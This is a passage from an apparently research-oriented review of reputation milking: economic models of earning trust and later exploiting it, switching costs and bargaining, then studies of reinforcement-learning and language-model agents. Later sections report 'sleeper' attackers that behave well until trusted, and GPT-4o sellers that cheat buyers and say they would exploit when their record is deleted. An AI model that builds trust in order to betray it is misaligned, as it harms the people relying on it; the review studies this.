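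Liu and Skrzypacz compare this to a financial bubble. An investor may knowingly buy an overpriced share if she expects to sell it to someone who knows less. Similarly, customers who know the truth about the seller can safely trust her while her record is improving, and she later exploits a customer who doesn't know it. Phelan's households trust a government again because it may have changed, whereas these informed customers know that the seller hasn't changed and rely on other people's ignorance to keep her honest for now.

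In the running example, the effect of past behavior on the score also fades, but gradually. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.05, exploiting customers just once increases the agent's earnings if its score is above about 0.974. An agent that plans to keep exploiting them should wait until about 0.986, because each exploitation also reduces the gain from the next. Its score then drops to about 0.937, and it exploits again after roughly thirty honest rounds. Each exploitation adds only about 0.006 to the agent's earnings, compared with nearly 1 from an honest round.

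### What the models assume about reasoning

The customers and households in these equilibrium models don't know which type they are facing, but they know exactly how an opportunist behaves at each stage of the cycle. They can therefore work out how likely each type is to cheat them today and update their beliefs correctly afterward.

Jehiel and Samuelson (2011), in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, consider this too demanding, so their customers reason more simply. They know how often each type is honest on average, but assume that this rate never changes. A patient opportunist starts by building a reputation, or by exploiting one if customers already trust her. After that, she cheats as often as she can without losing their trust. Even with more evidence, the customers may never discover what she is, because they interpret it as if her rate of honesty were constant.

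Customers who only count a seller's honest sales are just as easy to manipulate. Suppose they trust her whenever at least half of her past sales were honest, and the payoffs are the same as in the one-sale record above. Once she has their trust, she can alternate between honesty and cheating and earn an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 2 for constant honesty. Jehiel and Samuelson show that a very patient agent's best possible payoff in their model is the same as against customers who count this way. The customers in the running example, who follow a score, are similar.

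The models also require the agent to randomize at precise odds that it has no incentive to get right. Until it has full trust, Phelan's opportunist gets the same payoff from honesty and betrayal, yet it has to choose betrayal with 51% probability in one round and 53% in the next. These odds matter only because they make the households willing to produce. An agent that learned from its own rewards would have nothing to push it toward them, and if it drifted away, the households' trust would no longer be justified.

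A learning agent may also miss a cycle that would benefit it. To find one in the running example, it would have to exploit its customers when its score was very high, spend about thirty rounds repairing the damage, and then notice a net gain of 0.006.

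## Can a good name be cashed in through hard demands?

In the models so far, an agent that exploits its partners damages its own record. A hard demand can avoid this damage because it breaks no promise. Suppose a small firm picks a bookkeeping service for its excellent ratings, moves all its accounts there and trains its staff to use it. A year later, the service doubles its price. It has still delivered everything it promised, which never included keeping the price down.

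A score that counts only broken promises will treat this as good conduct. In the running example, an agent at 0.8 that makes a hard demand worth the usual g of 0.5 still earns 1.2 that round, but its score rises to 0.82 instead of falling to 0.72. It can repeat the demand every round while its score climbs toward 1. No recency weight or cut-off will deter it, because the score never falls. The only limit is what its partners would lose by leaving. If leaving would cost them just 0.1 per unit of business, g can't be more than 0.1, and the agent earns at most 0.88. (Ratings that customers write themselves may catch some hard demands, since an angry customer can complain about anything.)

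### A low price, then a high one

Economists call the cost of leaving a supplier a switching cost. It includes the time spent learning a new system and the price of equipment that fits only one supplier. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey the research on switching costs and report an estimate of about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank customers.

The simplest model in their survey has two periods. Suppose two bookkeeping services each spend $10 a year serving a customer, and switching between them costs her $4. Neither can commit in the first year to a second-year price. In the second year the rival will offer to serve her for $10, so her current supplier can charge just under $14. Both know that whoever wins her will make an extra $4 later, so competition drives the first-year price down to $6. Over the two years she pays $20, which is what it costs to serve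 her.

She pays the same total even if she naively expects the price to stay at $6. The services are competing for her future business whether or not she has thought about it. (If one of them had lower costs than the other, her expectations would matter.)

Farrell and Klemperer also describe a version that goes on indefinitely, with new firms free to enter. With the same costs and a β of 0.95, customers pay $6.20 in their first year and $10.20 every year after that. The 20 cents a year above cost just repays the first-year loss of $3.80. This markup is similar to Shapiro's premium for honest firms, which also repays an early loss, so a price rise alone doesn't show that a supplier has exploited anyone.

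A good name can change this. Suppose customers trust one of the two services to charge $10 in both years. If it charges just under $10 in the first year, a customer will choose it over a rival that offers $6 now but that she expects to charge $14 later. If the trusted service then charges her $14 too, it has milked its reputation without breaking a promise, and she pays almost $24 in total. Because she trusted it, she gave up the $4 discount she would have received from a supplier she expected to raise its price.

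To detect a supplier that exploits its good name by making hard demands, a reputation score would have to record how the supplier's terms change once customers depend on it. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that firms could build a reputation for treating old and new customers alike, a practice that customers can understand and check fairly easily.

### When competition doesn't return the gain

Even without misplaced trust, customers often don't get the supplier's later gain back as an early discount. If switching cost $15 instead of $4, the first-year price would have to be minus $5, and a supplier that paid people to sign up would attract many who took the money and left. Suppliers may instead spend the expected gain on advertising, which leaves customers without the discount and suppliers no richer.

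The discount may also go to someone other than the buyer who later pays the higher price, in which case it does not compensate that buyer. Farrell and Klemperer mention the drug company NAPP, which charged British hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the follow-on market outside them.

Competition is weaker when suppliers have to charge old and new customers the same price. A supplier with many old customers gains more by keeping its price high than by cutting it to attract new ones, which lets its smaller rivals charge more too. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs usually raise profits in such markets, though there are exceptions.

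When suppliers can charge new customers less and some customers find switching harder than others, profits also depend on the number of suppliers. With only two, a customer who leaves one can only go to the other, so both make a profit overall. With three or more selling the same thing, at least two compete for anyone who leaves, so suppliers give up their later gain in advance through lower prices for new customers.

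A contract that fixes the future price may not help if the supplier can let quality drop instead. Farrell and Klemperer point out that an incomplete contract can be worse than none, because the supplier may exploit the customer in a more wasteful way.

A supplier must weigh a higher price now against having more customers later. As with outright cheating, an impatient supplier is more inclined to take the money now. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Chevalier and Scharfstein, which found that in recessions the supermarket chains shortest of money raised their prices relative to other chains. A chain that urgently needs cash behaves like an impatient one, as if its β were low. Campello and Fluck later found larger effects of this kind in industries with higher switching costs.

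### A name for stubbornness

The bookkeeping service sets a price without negotiating. If the customer could negotiate, she and the service would be dividing the $4 she would lose by leaving, and the service would benefit if she thought it would never back down. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore help an agent get more from its existing partners, though a reputation for fairness is what attracts partners.

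In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) study two people who have to divide a sum of money. Each might be obstinate, meaning they will never accept less than a fixed share. A reasonable person can gain by pretending to be obstinate, so reasonable people also hold out, each giving in at a random moment. The longer someone holds out, the more likely they seem to be truly obstinate.

Suppose Ann demands 60 cents of a dollar and Bob demands 70. They are equally impatient, and each has a 1% chance of being obstinate. Bob then gives in immediately 68% of the time. Ann can expect about 50 cents if she is reasonable, and Bob can expect only 40 if he is.

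Bob does worse because he asks for more. Ann is offering him 40 cents, while he is offering her 30, so he loses more by waiting. He will wait only if she is more likely to give in soon, so a reasonable Ann has to give in at a rate one third higher than his. If she still hasn't given in after a while, that is stronger evidence that she is obstinate than it would be for Bob. His reputation for obstinacy would therefore grow more slowly than hers, and he has to give in at the start often enough to make up the difference.

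When obstinacy is very rare and people might be obstinate about many different shares, each side's share depends only on patience, so two equally patient people split the money evenly. But *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains a result by Roger Myerson that if only one of them might be obstinate and offers are frequent, she gets nearly everything she demands, even if she is the less patient of the two. A large company that bargains with one unknown customer after another may be in a similar position.

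*Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2014) found that people imitate obstinate bargainers in the laboratory. In the experiment, as Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, some participants didn't know whether they faced another person or a computer with a fixed demand. They made the computer's demand more often than participants who knew they faced a person. But many still asked for an even split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. The computers did not learn, and none of the studies in this section tests whether a learning program would learn on its own to make hard demands.

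### How far the chance to leave limits the demand

Stubbornness works only on a partner who would rather give in than leave. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, show that when leaving is better than accepting the obstinate demand, both sides reveal that they are reasonable as soon as they can. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a dollar. Each could pretend to insist on 70 cents, but either could get 35 cents by leaving. If Ann became convinced that Bob was obstinate, she would leave, because giving in would bring her only 30 cents. Bob would do the same. Neither gains by pretending, so they agree at once on a nearly even split.

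If Bob insisted on 60 cents instead, Ann would get 40 by giving in, so she would no longer prefer to leave. The chance to leave therefore rules out extreme demands but not those just below the point where the partner would leave. The price of just under $14 in the bookkeeping example is such a demand. Fanning and Wolitzky similarly note that Compte and Jehiel's result matters most when the only obstinate demands people might make are aggressive ones.

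*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) models bargaining between a seller and a buyer who may each be obstinate about a price. When obstinacy is very rare and buyers vary widely, the seller's price stays below the higher of two amounts: the lowest outside option of any buyer, or half the lowest value that any buyer puts on the good. The buyer accepts that price immediately or leaves. For example, if the lowest outside option were $30 and the lowest value were $100, the price would be under $50.

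Letting people leave easily can also be wasteful. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Atakan and Ekmekci in which firms and workers can look for new partners at almost no cost, and some on each side always insist on a fixed share. Nobody gives in at the start, because anyone who expected partners to do so could do better by looking for another one. If each side's obstinate members demanded 70 cents of every dollar, the two sides would end up with only 60 cents between them. It isn't clear whether this would still happen if people could insist on more moderate shares. In an experiment by Heggedal and colleagues, people imitated aggressive demands less when they could leave, but they left too often, so the bargaining was no more efficient.

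### Going to court to look strong

An agent can also get better terms by convincing its partners that it would do well without an agreement. In *Gambling Reputation*, Lee and Liu (2013) study a firm that faces one claimant after another. The firm knows whether its legal position is strong or weak, but the claimants don't. Each claimant names a sum, and if the firm refuses to pay, a court decides.

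Suppose a strong firm pays $40,000 on average in court, a weak one pays $60,000, and a trial costs the claimant $5,000. A claimant who thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm is strong expects to net $45,000 by going to court, so he won't settle for the $40,000 that a strong firm would pay. Once he thinks the chance is above 75%, he expects to net less than $40,000 from a trial, so he accepts that amount even from a weak firm.

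A weak firm that admits its weakness will pay $60,000 per case from then on, so a patient one prefers to fight and hope for lucky verdicts. If each verdict gives only a little information, a weak firm that others initially think is 50% likely to be strong has about a one in three chance of raising that estimate to 75%. If the estimate starts at 20%, the chance is about one in twelve.

If the firm succeeds, its good name can last forever, because the claimants now settle. The firm profits from these settlements, which also prevent the verdicts that could expose it. By contrast, a seller who cheats her customers gives them new evidence about her, and Cripps and colleagues found that an opportunist's reputation eventually disappears when evidence keeps arriving.

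Lee and Liu's example is the drug company Merck, which refused to settle a series of lawsuits. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but won most of the others over the next two years. It then settled 27,000 more for $4.85 billion, or about $180,000 each, far less than experts had first predicted. This history is equally consistent with a weak firm that got lucky and a strong firm, which would not have been exploiting anybody.

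### Fair first, stubborn later

An agent would do best with a reputation for fairness while its partners are choosing whom to deal with, and a reputation for stubbornness once they depend on it. It is hard to have both, because a long record of compromise gives partners good reason to expect more of it. In Abreu and Gul's theory, a bargainer who abandons her demand shows that she was never obstinate, and she soon has to accept the other side's terms.

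But people can also become stubborn. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by Kambe in which everyone starts out reasonable but may become committed to a demand after making it. A record of past compromise would then be weaker evidence that someone will compromise again. The bookkeeping service doesn't need a reputation for stubbornness if it can set a price and let the customer choose between paying and leaving.

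The agent also has to hide its hard demands from new partners. If they hear about the $14 price, they will insist on the $6 introductory offer, and its reputation for fairness will no longer earn it anything. It could regain that reputation if its record expired, as in Liu's model, or if people thought it might have changed. Fanning and Wolitzky list this kind of repeated bargaining among the field's open questions, along with how commitment is gained and lost over time.

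An agent can be known for both qualities if it always insists on an even split. Doing so attracts partners, and in Abreu and Gul's theory it is also the strongest position when both sides are equally patient and obstinacy is very rare. But the agent is not milking its reputation, because its partners get the terms they expected.

### What sellers on Taobao earn from their ratings

The best evidence here on investing in a reputation and earning from it later comes from Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. Fan, Ju and Xiao (2016), in *Reputation Premium and Reputation Management*, followed a quarter of all sellers there from March 2010 to April 2011. A Taobao seller gains a point for each positive rating and loses one for each negative, and her total determines the grade buyers see beside her name. Fan and colleagues estimated what happens when a seller moves up one grade.

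| Effect of one grade more | Established sellers | New sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | +38% | −17% |
| Number of sales | +26% | +5% |
| Average revenue per sale | +4% | −3% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that new sellers cut their prices to sell more and reach the next grade sooner, while established sellers benefit from the reputation they have built. The pattern also appears within one group of sellers, who all joined in April 2010. After they passed 250 points, a higher grade did more for their prices, sales and revenue than before.

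The 17% fall in revenue is less certain than it looks, because selling 5% more at prices 3% lower should slightly raise revenue. The revenue estimate counts months with no sales as one Chinese cent, so a few such months can change it greatly. The estimate for revenue per sale leaves those months out. The price cuts are therefore better evidence of investment than the fall in revenue.

Fan and colleagues also write that cutting prices makes new sellers less likely to survive, but their estimate of this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For established sellers, one more grade raises the chance of still being in business a year later by about 9 percentage points.

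The later earnings look like a fair return. Buyers could see the price before they paid, and they could choose another seller next time. Taobao also held their money until they confirmed delivery or the dispute period ended. Nothing in these results suggests that established sellers delivered less than buyers expected, although the data do not measure quality directly. About 99.5% of ratings were positive for both groups, but this is weak evidence because Taobao recorded a positive rating whenever a buyer left none.

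Fan and colleagues contrast these sellers with an eBay user, described by Brown and Morgan, who sold jokes for a penny each to collect positive ratings and then began selling undeveloped land. Those ratings were a poor guide for land buyers, even if the user had delivered every joke as promised.

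## Do reinforcement-learning agents discover the cycle when partners can choose?

A reinforcement-learning agent begins with no knowledge of its task and learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers have trained such agents with reputations, with a choice of partners, and occasionally with both. None of the studies described below reports an agent that learned to build up its reputation score and then exploit it. This is limited evidence that agents don't discover the cycle, because most of these agents could not have learned it however long they trained. Some couldn't see their own score, and for others a better score brought no extra partners.

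### What a learner needs

Most of the experiments use Q-learning. For every action in every situation, the agent estimates the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterward. After each round, it adds the reward it just received to β times its highest estimate for the situation it is now in. It then moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way toward that sum.

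Suppose the agent in the running example has a score of 0.8, a β of 0.95, and an estimate of 15 for honest play. It plays honestly, earns 0.8 and moves to a score of 0.82, where its best estimate is 16. It then calculates a new value for honest play at 0.8, which is 0.8 + 0.95 × 16 = 16. If the agent corrects a tenth of the error each time, its estimate rises from 15 to 15.1. In most rounds it takes the action with the highest estimate, but it occasionally picks one at random, which is called exploration, in case its estimates are wrong.

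Suppose there are finitely many situations, the customers' rule never changes, and a Q-learning agent sees everything that affects its future rewards. If the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its corrections at a suitable rate, its estimates are mathematically guaranteed to approach the true values. In the running example, it would therefore eventually find the cycle whenever the cycle is the best policy. In practice, it may fail to do so for several reasons.

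The agent has to see its own score to discover the cycle. Exploiting brings an immediate reward, but the resulting losses are spread over dozens of later rounds. An agent that sees its score doesn't have to wait for these losses, because its estimate for the lower score already includes them. An agent that can't see its score gets a large reward followed by many slightly worse rounds, which it can't connect with anything it did. It also can't wait for the right moment to exploit, because it can't tell a score of 0.6 from one of 0.98.

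The agent also has to explore at a suitable rate. The cycle at λ = 0.05 needs about thirty honest rounds in a row. If the agent acts at random in 5% of rounds, and half of those random acts are exploitative, it will complete 47% of these runs without exploiting by chance. If it acts at random in 20% of rounds, that falls to 4%. But an agent that explores in only one round out of a thousand will try exploiting by chance once in 2,000 rounds on average, and most of those tries may come at the wrong score.

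Even then, the gain of about 0.006 per exploitation may be too small for the agent to detect. Its estimates at the top of the scale are close to 20, so they have to be accurate to about 0.03% to reveal the gain. Rare large prizes are much easier to learn about. In the earlier version, where one round in twenty offers a g of 2, taking the prize at a perfect score is worth about 1.3 more than refusing it, roughly 200 times the gain here.

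Finally, partners have to respond to the score. If they ignore it, the agent has no reason to be honest. If they are learning too, the guarantee no longer applies, because what the agent learned about the value of a good score may be out of date.

### How far ahead the learner looks

In reinforcement learning, the programmer chooses β (most papers call it γ), often without considering reputation, but this choice can determine whether the trained agent is honest. The table applies the earlier condition for lasting honesty with m = 1 and g = 0.5, then shows the best policy at λ = 0.10 once the agent's score has settled.

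| Discount factor (β) | Lowest λ that keeps the agent honest | Best policy at λ = 0.10 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | Exploit one round in 3 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | Exploit one round in 15 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | Always honest | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | Always honest | 1.00 |

With a β of 0.8, the agent exploits its customers when its score reaches about 0.70, works honestly for two rounds, and exploits them again. It earns 22% less per round than an honest agent because it is maximizing the discounted reward that its programmer specified, which gives little weight to anything more than a few rounds away. A researcher who looked only at average earnings might think that the training had failed.

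A designer who wants honest trading agents can therefore raise β instead of changing the score. But that works only for agents the designer trains. A marketplace cannot control the β of agents that other people bring to it.

### Choosing partners by their last act

The best-known experiment on partner choice is *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). It trained groups of Q-learners that weighted future rewards heavily, with a β of 0.99. In each round, every agent picked a partner, who could not refuse, and the two played a Prisoner's Dilemma. They earned 3 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 4 and the other earned nothing. Before choosing, an agent could see what each of the others had done in its last game.

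With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also learned to defect at first. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had become better at finding partners who had just cooperated, and they defected against them. Exploitation began to fall at around 5,000 episodes, as more agents learned to copy their partner's last act (tit-for-tat). By 10,000 episodes, 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation was more common than exploitation. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

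During the wave of exploitation in the middle, the victims were the agents with good records. This differs from milking, in which an agent uses its own good record to attract victims. A good record brought little benefit at that stage. Anastassacos and colleagues found that habitual defectors who were often picked earned hardly more than the rest, because the agents who picked them usually defected too.

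These agents could not have learned to milk a reputation. When playing, each agent saw only its partner's last act, so it had four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last act, or do the opposite of it. None of these depends on the agent's own record, so an agent couldn't cooperate in order to be picked and then defect because it had been picked.

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that a record of one act could let an agent cooperate occasionally to attract a cooperative partner and then exploit it, and that the earlier study did not explore this. The payoffs might have discouraged this strategy anyway. Once most agents cooperate, a defector gains only 1 from a game and may lose an invitation worth 3 in the next round. In the terms of the running example, λ is 1 and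 g is a third of m, so a patient agent should stay honest.

Learning was also sensitive to how much the agents explored. When they explored more, they went through the phases faster but cooperated less in the end. When they explored too little, they did not reach cooperation even with twice as many episodes.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why partner choice teaches agents to cooperate. The model represents each agent as a single number, its probability of cooperating, which training gradually raises or lowers. An agent earns b if its partner cooperates, and defecting always earns it an extra c. Under one rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperate, and otherwise the agent draws a new partner at random.

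An agent that cooperates in both rounds of a two-round episode gives up 2c. In return, it is more likely to keep a cooperative partner for the second round, which is worth b times the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Training therefore pushes agents toward cooperation if b times the variance exceeds 2c. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, the variance is zero, a new partner is as good as the old one, and the agents drift toward defection. The variance can't exceed one quarter, so b has to be more than eight times c for training to favor cooperation, though longer episodes relax this requirement.

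We can't tell from this model whether agents would find the cycle, because an agent with one fixed probability of cooperating cannot be honest while its reputation is low and dishonest once it is high.

### Reputations that attract no partners

In other early experiments, the agents had reputations but no choice of partner. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues paired ten Q-learners at random, again with a β of 0.99. An agent was labelled good if it cooperated with a good partner or defected against a bad one, and bad if it did the reverse. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by more.

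Evolutionary models, in which agents copy their more successful neighbors, predict about 70% cooperation under this rule when the benefit is 5. The Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did with a label that carried no information. Even with a benefit of 10, they reached only about 40%. This is probably because a good label helps an agent only if others reward it, and at the start of training nobody does. When the researchers programmed two in ten agents to cooperate only with partners labeled good, the others learned to do the same.

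The paper lists sixteen rules an agent could follow if it knew both its own label and its partner's. One is a small-scale version of milking: the agent does whatever repairs a bad label and defects whenever its label is good. The Q-learners saw only their partners' labels, so they couldn't have learned this rule. It would also have been a poor choice among partners who reward good labels, because each defection would save the agent 1 but forfeit a benefit of 5 in the next round.

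McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, went further by making reputation part of the reward. Their agents played Clean Up, a video game in which five players collect apples from an orchard for one point each. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and a player who leaves to clean the river can't pick apples while cleaning it.

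Each agent lost 2.4 to 3 points for every unit its cleaning fell below the group average, and 0.16 to 0.20 points for every unit above it. In one condition players could tell who had cleaned, and in the other they were mostly anonymous. Both the agents and groups drawn from 120 human participants cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable.

These agents could not choose partners either, and they had little reason to build up a reputation and then exploit it. They lost points directly for falling behind the average, and they also lost a few for getting ahead of it.

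The identifiable agents' behavior could still be mistaken for the cycle. They took turns at the river, so someone who watched only one of them would have seen it contribute for a while and then collect apples. But nobody relied on that agent and lost as a result, and the groups that took turns the most earned the most. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) uses a similar model and again finds that human groups divide the work by time rather than by territory.

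### A lifetime score and a captive partner

Dasgupta and Musolesi came closest to giving their agents everything they needed to discover the cycle. Five agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and in some versions they chose their partners by public score. An agent gained a point for cooperating and lost one for defecting. It could also give up some reward to punish another agent, which raised the punisher's score by two if the victim had defected and lowered it by three if the victim had cooperated. In the versions where agents could punish defectors they had not played against, each agent saw its own and its partner's scores and last actions.

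Several features of this design favored milking. An agent had to stay with its chosen partner for ten rounds, so the partner could defect ten times before the agent could leave. The score covered an agent's whole life, so each act mattered less as the record grew. After cooperating for 1,000 episodes, an agent would have a score of at least 10,000, and defecting in all ten rounds of the next episode would leave that score only 20 points lower than cooperating would. The discount factor β was 0.9, so a reward ten rounds away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

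But an agent that defected also risked a fine of 3 each time someone punished it, which could make it cooperate even without the score. All the populations learned to cooperate when punishing a defector brought the punisher a net profit of 2, and none did when it brought a net loss of 3. When punishment was profitable and agents could choose their partners freely, nearly all the agents chosen had mostly cooperated in the previous episode.

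Dasgupta and Musolesi report these results for whole populations. They do not say whether any single agent behaved differently when its score was high, so their results do not show whether the cycle occurred.

A different kind of cycle appeared in populations where agents could punish only their own partners and could not choose them. After about 750 episodes, cooperation began to fluctuate slightly. Cooperation rose, free-riding followed, and punishment then increased again. These swings did not appear when agents could choose their partners, so they can't have come from agents using a good score to attract partners.

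### Swings in training and deliberate cycles

When cooperation in a population rises and falls during training, the agents are updating their estimates, so an agent that cooperates in episode 700 may defect in episode 800. A milker can alternate in this way even if its estimates stay fixed. It acts honestly when its reputation score is 0.8 and exploits its partners when the score is 0.99. Honesty raises the score and exploitation lowers it, so the milker's own conduct keeps the cycle going.

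After training stops, we can tell milking from a phase of learning by showing the same agent different scores, as suggested earlier. If its recent defections were just a phase of learning, it should act the same way at every score, whereas a milker's choice should change as the score passes a threshold.

The running example suggests a second test: retraining the agent with a different β. At λ = 0.10, the cycle should appear at β = 0.9 and disappear at β = 0.95. A swing caused by many agents learning at once might also change with β, but there is no reason to expect it to stop where the condition predicts.

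### Newer designs

Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that resembles the running example in several ways. Its 400 agents sit on a grid and play with four fixed neighbors, who also rate them. An agent's reputation is a running average of these ratings between 0 and 1, and each agent sees its own reputation and its neighbors'. An agent's reward is its game payoff multiplied by a factor that, in the main setting, rises from 0.6 at the worst reputation to 1 at the best.

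An agent therefore gains most from exploiting its neighbors when its reputation is high, as in the running example. It can't attract new partners, but the reward formula has much the same effect as if it could. An agent could in principle learn to build its reputation and then exploit it.

There is little evidence that many agents discovered the cycle. At the end of training, agents who defected had an average reputation below 0.1. If most of them had been exploiting a good reputation, their average should have been much higher, unless reputations collapsed almost immediately after a defection. Ren and colleagues did not track individual agents over time, so they could have missed a few that were milking their reputations.

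Some agents in the tests ignored the reputation factor and optimized only for their payoffs from the games. When these agents made up 10% of the population, cooperation fell from 82% to 35% in the mildest of the four dilemmas tested. With 30%, it disappeared. These agents had no reason to build a reputation, so the result shows that the system is fragile, but not that any agent built trust and then exploited it.

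*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40,000 Q-learners on a grid, also with fixed neighbors. Each agent has a reputation score from 0 to 100, and it experiments less often when its score is above its neighbors' average and more often when it is below. In most of the simulations, reputation also counts toward the agent's reward.

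At a typical setting, the basic exploration rate is 2%. It falls to about 0.3% for an agent whose reputation is 50 points above its neighbors' and rises to about 12% for one 50 points below. Half of the random acts are defections, so the agent with the good reputation defects by chance about once in 600 rounds. This adjustment helps cooperation, partly because agents with good reputations make fewer accidental defections. It also gives them far fewer chances to discover that a high score is worth exploiting.

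Even if the agents had discovered the cycle, they couldn't have used it very well. They remember only whether they cooperated or defected last time, so the only cycle they can follow is to alternate between the two. In the running example with λ = 0.05, alternating earns about 0.63 per round, much less than honesty. An agent with this memory would do better to stay honest even where a thirty-round cycle was the best policy.

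Li and colleagues found that the more heavily the score punished defection by high-reputation agents, the more agents preferred to repeat their last act. This happened even though β was only 0.8, which should make agents more inclined to exploit. Under heavier punishment, most agents with high scores were cooperators and most with low scores were defectors. If defecting costs 3 points above the halfway mark, an agent with a perfect score would have to defect 17 times in a row to fall below 50, so widespread milking would have left many defectors with high scores. Their absence suggests that milking was rare here, but agents that could see their scores might have behaved differently.

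None of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments varied the stakes from round to round, so their agents never had the chance to build a good reputation and then exploit it for a rare, large payoff.

### Training an agent to beat a score

A more direct approach is to keep the scoring rule fixed and look for the most profitable way to cheat it. Partners then no longer learn at the same time, so the guarantee applies again to a single Q-learner that sees its score. This is also a fairer way to compare two scoring rules, since a fixed attack that fails against one rule may have been designed for the other.

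Researchers looked for such attacks before they turned to learning agents. In *Benchmarking reputation systems*, Bidgoly and Torkladani (2016) studied attackers who deceive a system through a sequence of misleading acts. They noted that most researchers tested for this with simulations, and proposed quantitative verification instead. *Identifying vulnerabilities in trust and reputation systems* (2019) argues that tests of individual systems tend to use rather simple attacks, and offers a method for finding complex attacks on existing trust models.

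An attack found this way shows a weakness in the scoring rule. It is weaker evidence of what an ordinary trading agent would learn, because that agent has to find the same sequence while other agents are changing, and its programmer may have given it a different β or hidden its score.

Learning agents can also be the ones trying to detect reputation milking. *Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (2025) trained three kinds of learner to defend a network of connected devices by spotting untrustworthy ones. One attack came from "sleeper" devices, which behave well until they have earned trust and then use it to do as much damage as possible. Defenders were measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a defender catches more attackers and raises fewer false alarms. All three scored between 0.11 and 0.16 against the sleepers, although the two that used deep learning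 scored a perfect 1 against an attacker that adapted to the defense.

While a sleeper is dormant, its good conduct is real, so the defender has nothing to detect. The study attributes the failure to trust systems that give extra weight to recent behavior, and suggests keeping a longer memory and watching for sudden changes in conduct. A longer memory may not help much, because it also preserves the good record the sleeper built before attacking. Watching for sudden changes seems more promising, but it can detect a sleeper only after the first betrayal.

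## Do language-model agents build trust in order to exploit it?

A language model can read a description of a market, see that buyers rely on ratings, and work out that a good rating is worth exploiting, whereas a reinforcement learner has to discover reputation milking by trial and error. To test whether language models do this, researchers have started having them run shops, play a board game about hidden loyalties, and decide whether to help strangers.

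The clearest case of a model earning trust in order to betray it comes from the board game, where it was instructed to deceive the other players. In the simulated shops, models said they would cheat if they had nothing to lose, and some did cheat, but little evidence suggests they built up good ratings first. When models knew which round would be the last, they often stopped cooperating long before it or never cooperated at all.

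### A market run by GPT-4o

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played all ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. The simulation ran five times under each set of rules. In each round, sellers decide how many good and bad products to make and how to describe them. Buyers see the description, the price and the seller's running totals of thumbs up and thumbs down, but they learn the true quality only after paying. They then rate the seller.

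The market fixes the prices, so a seller can cheat only by describing a bad product as a good one.

| What the seller offers | Seller's profit per item | Buyer's gain per item |
|---|---|---|
| A good product, described honestly | $4 | $4 |
| A bad product, described honestly | $1 | $1 |
| A bad product, described as good | $6 | −$4 |

Cheating earns 50% more per item than honestly selling a good product, as in the running example. But bad products are also cheaper to make, and a seller has only $18 to spend on production each round, enough for four good products or nine bad ones. A seller who cheats on every item can therefore earn $54 a round, compared with $16 for one who sells only good products. In the terms of the running example, m is 16 and g is 38. Because g is larger than m, no recency weight could keep such a seller honest, however patient it was.

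In practice, the sellers had even less reason to be honest, because their ratings had no effect on sales. The buyers had so much money that they bought every item on offer, whatever the seller's record. Unlike the agent in the running example, these sellers lost no business by cheating. Lei and colleagues work out that a seller who understood this would cheat on everything from the first round to the last. They therefore treat any honesty they observed as a fact about GPT-4o and not as a response to incentives. (If all ten sellers had cheated on everything, their goods would have cost $720 a round. The buyers had only $600, so about one item in six would have gone unsold, but cheating would still have paid best.)

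The sellers couldn't have known this at the start. Their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers and that some products might not sell. A seller who believed them had a reason to build a good rating, and perhaps to exploit it near the end, so it is still worth asking whether any did.

### What the sellers said they would do

The researchers also interviewed each seller in every round. They kept these interviews out of the sellers' memories so that the questions couldn't influence later decisions. Each question described a situation and offered two answers, one exploitative and one well behaved.

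| Situation described in the question | Share of exploitative answers |
|---|---|
| This is the last round, and your reputation is about to be deleted | 100% |
| You have many bad reviews because of past fraud, and you can start again with a clean record | 63% |
| The market has just opened, and buyers can't see your history | 43% |
| You could cut your prices to gain a high rating quickly | 23% |
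| Ratings appear only after a delay | 16% |

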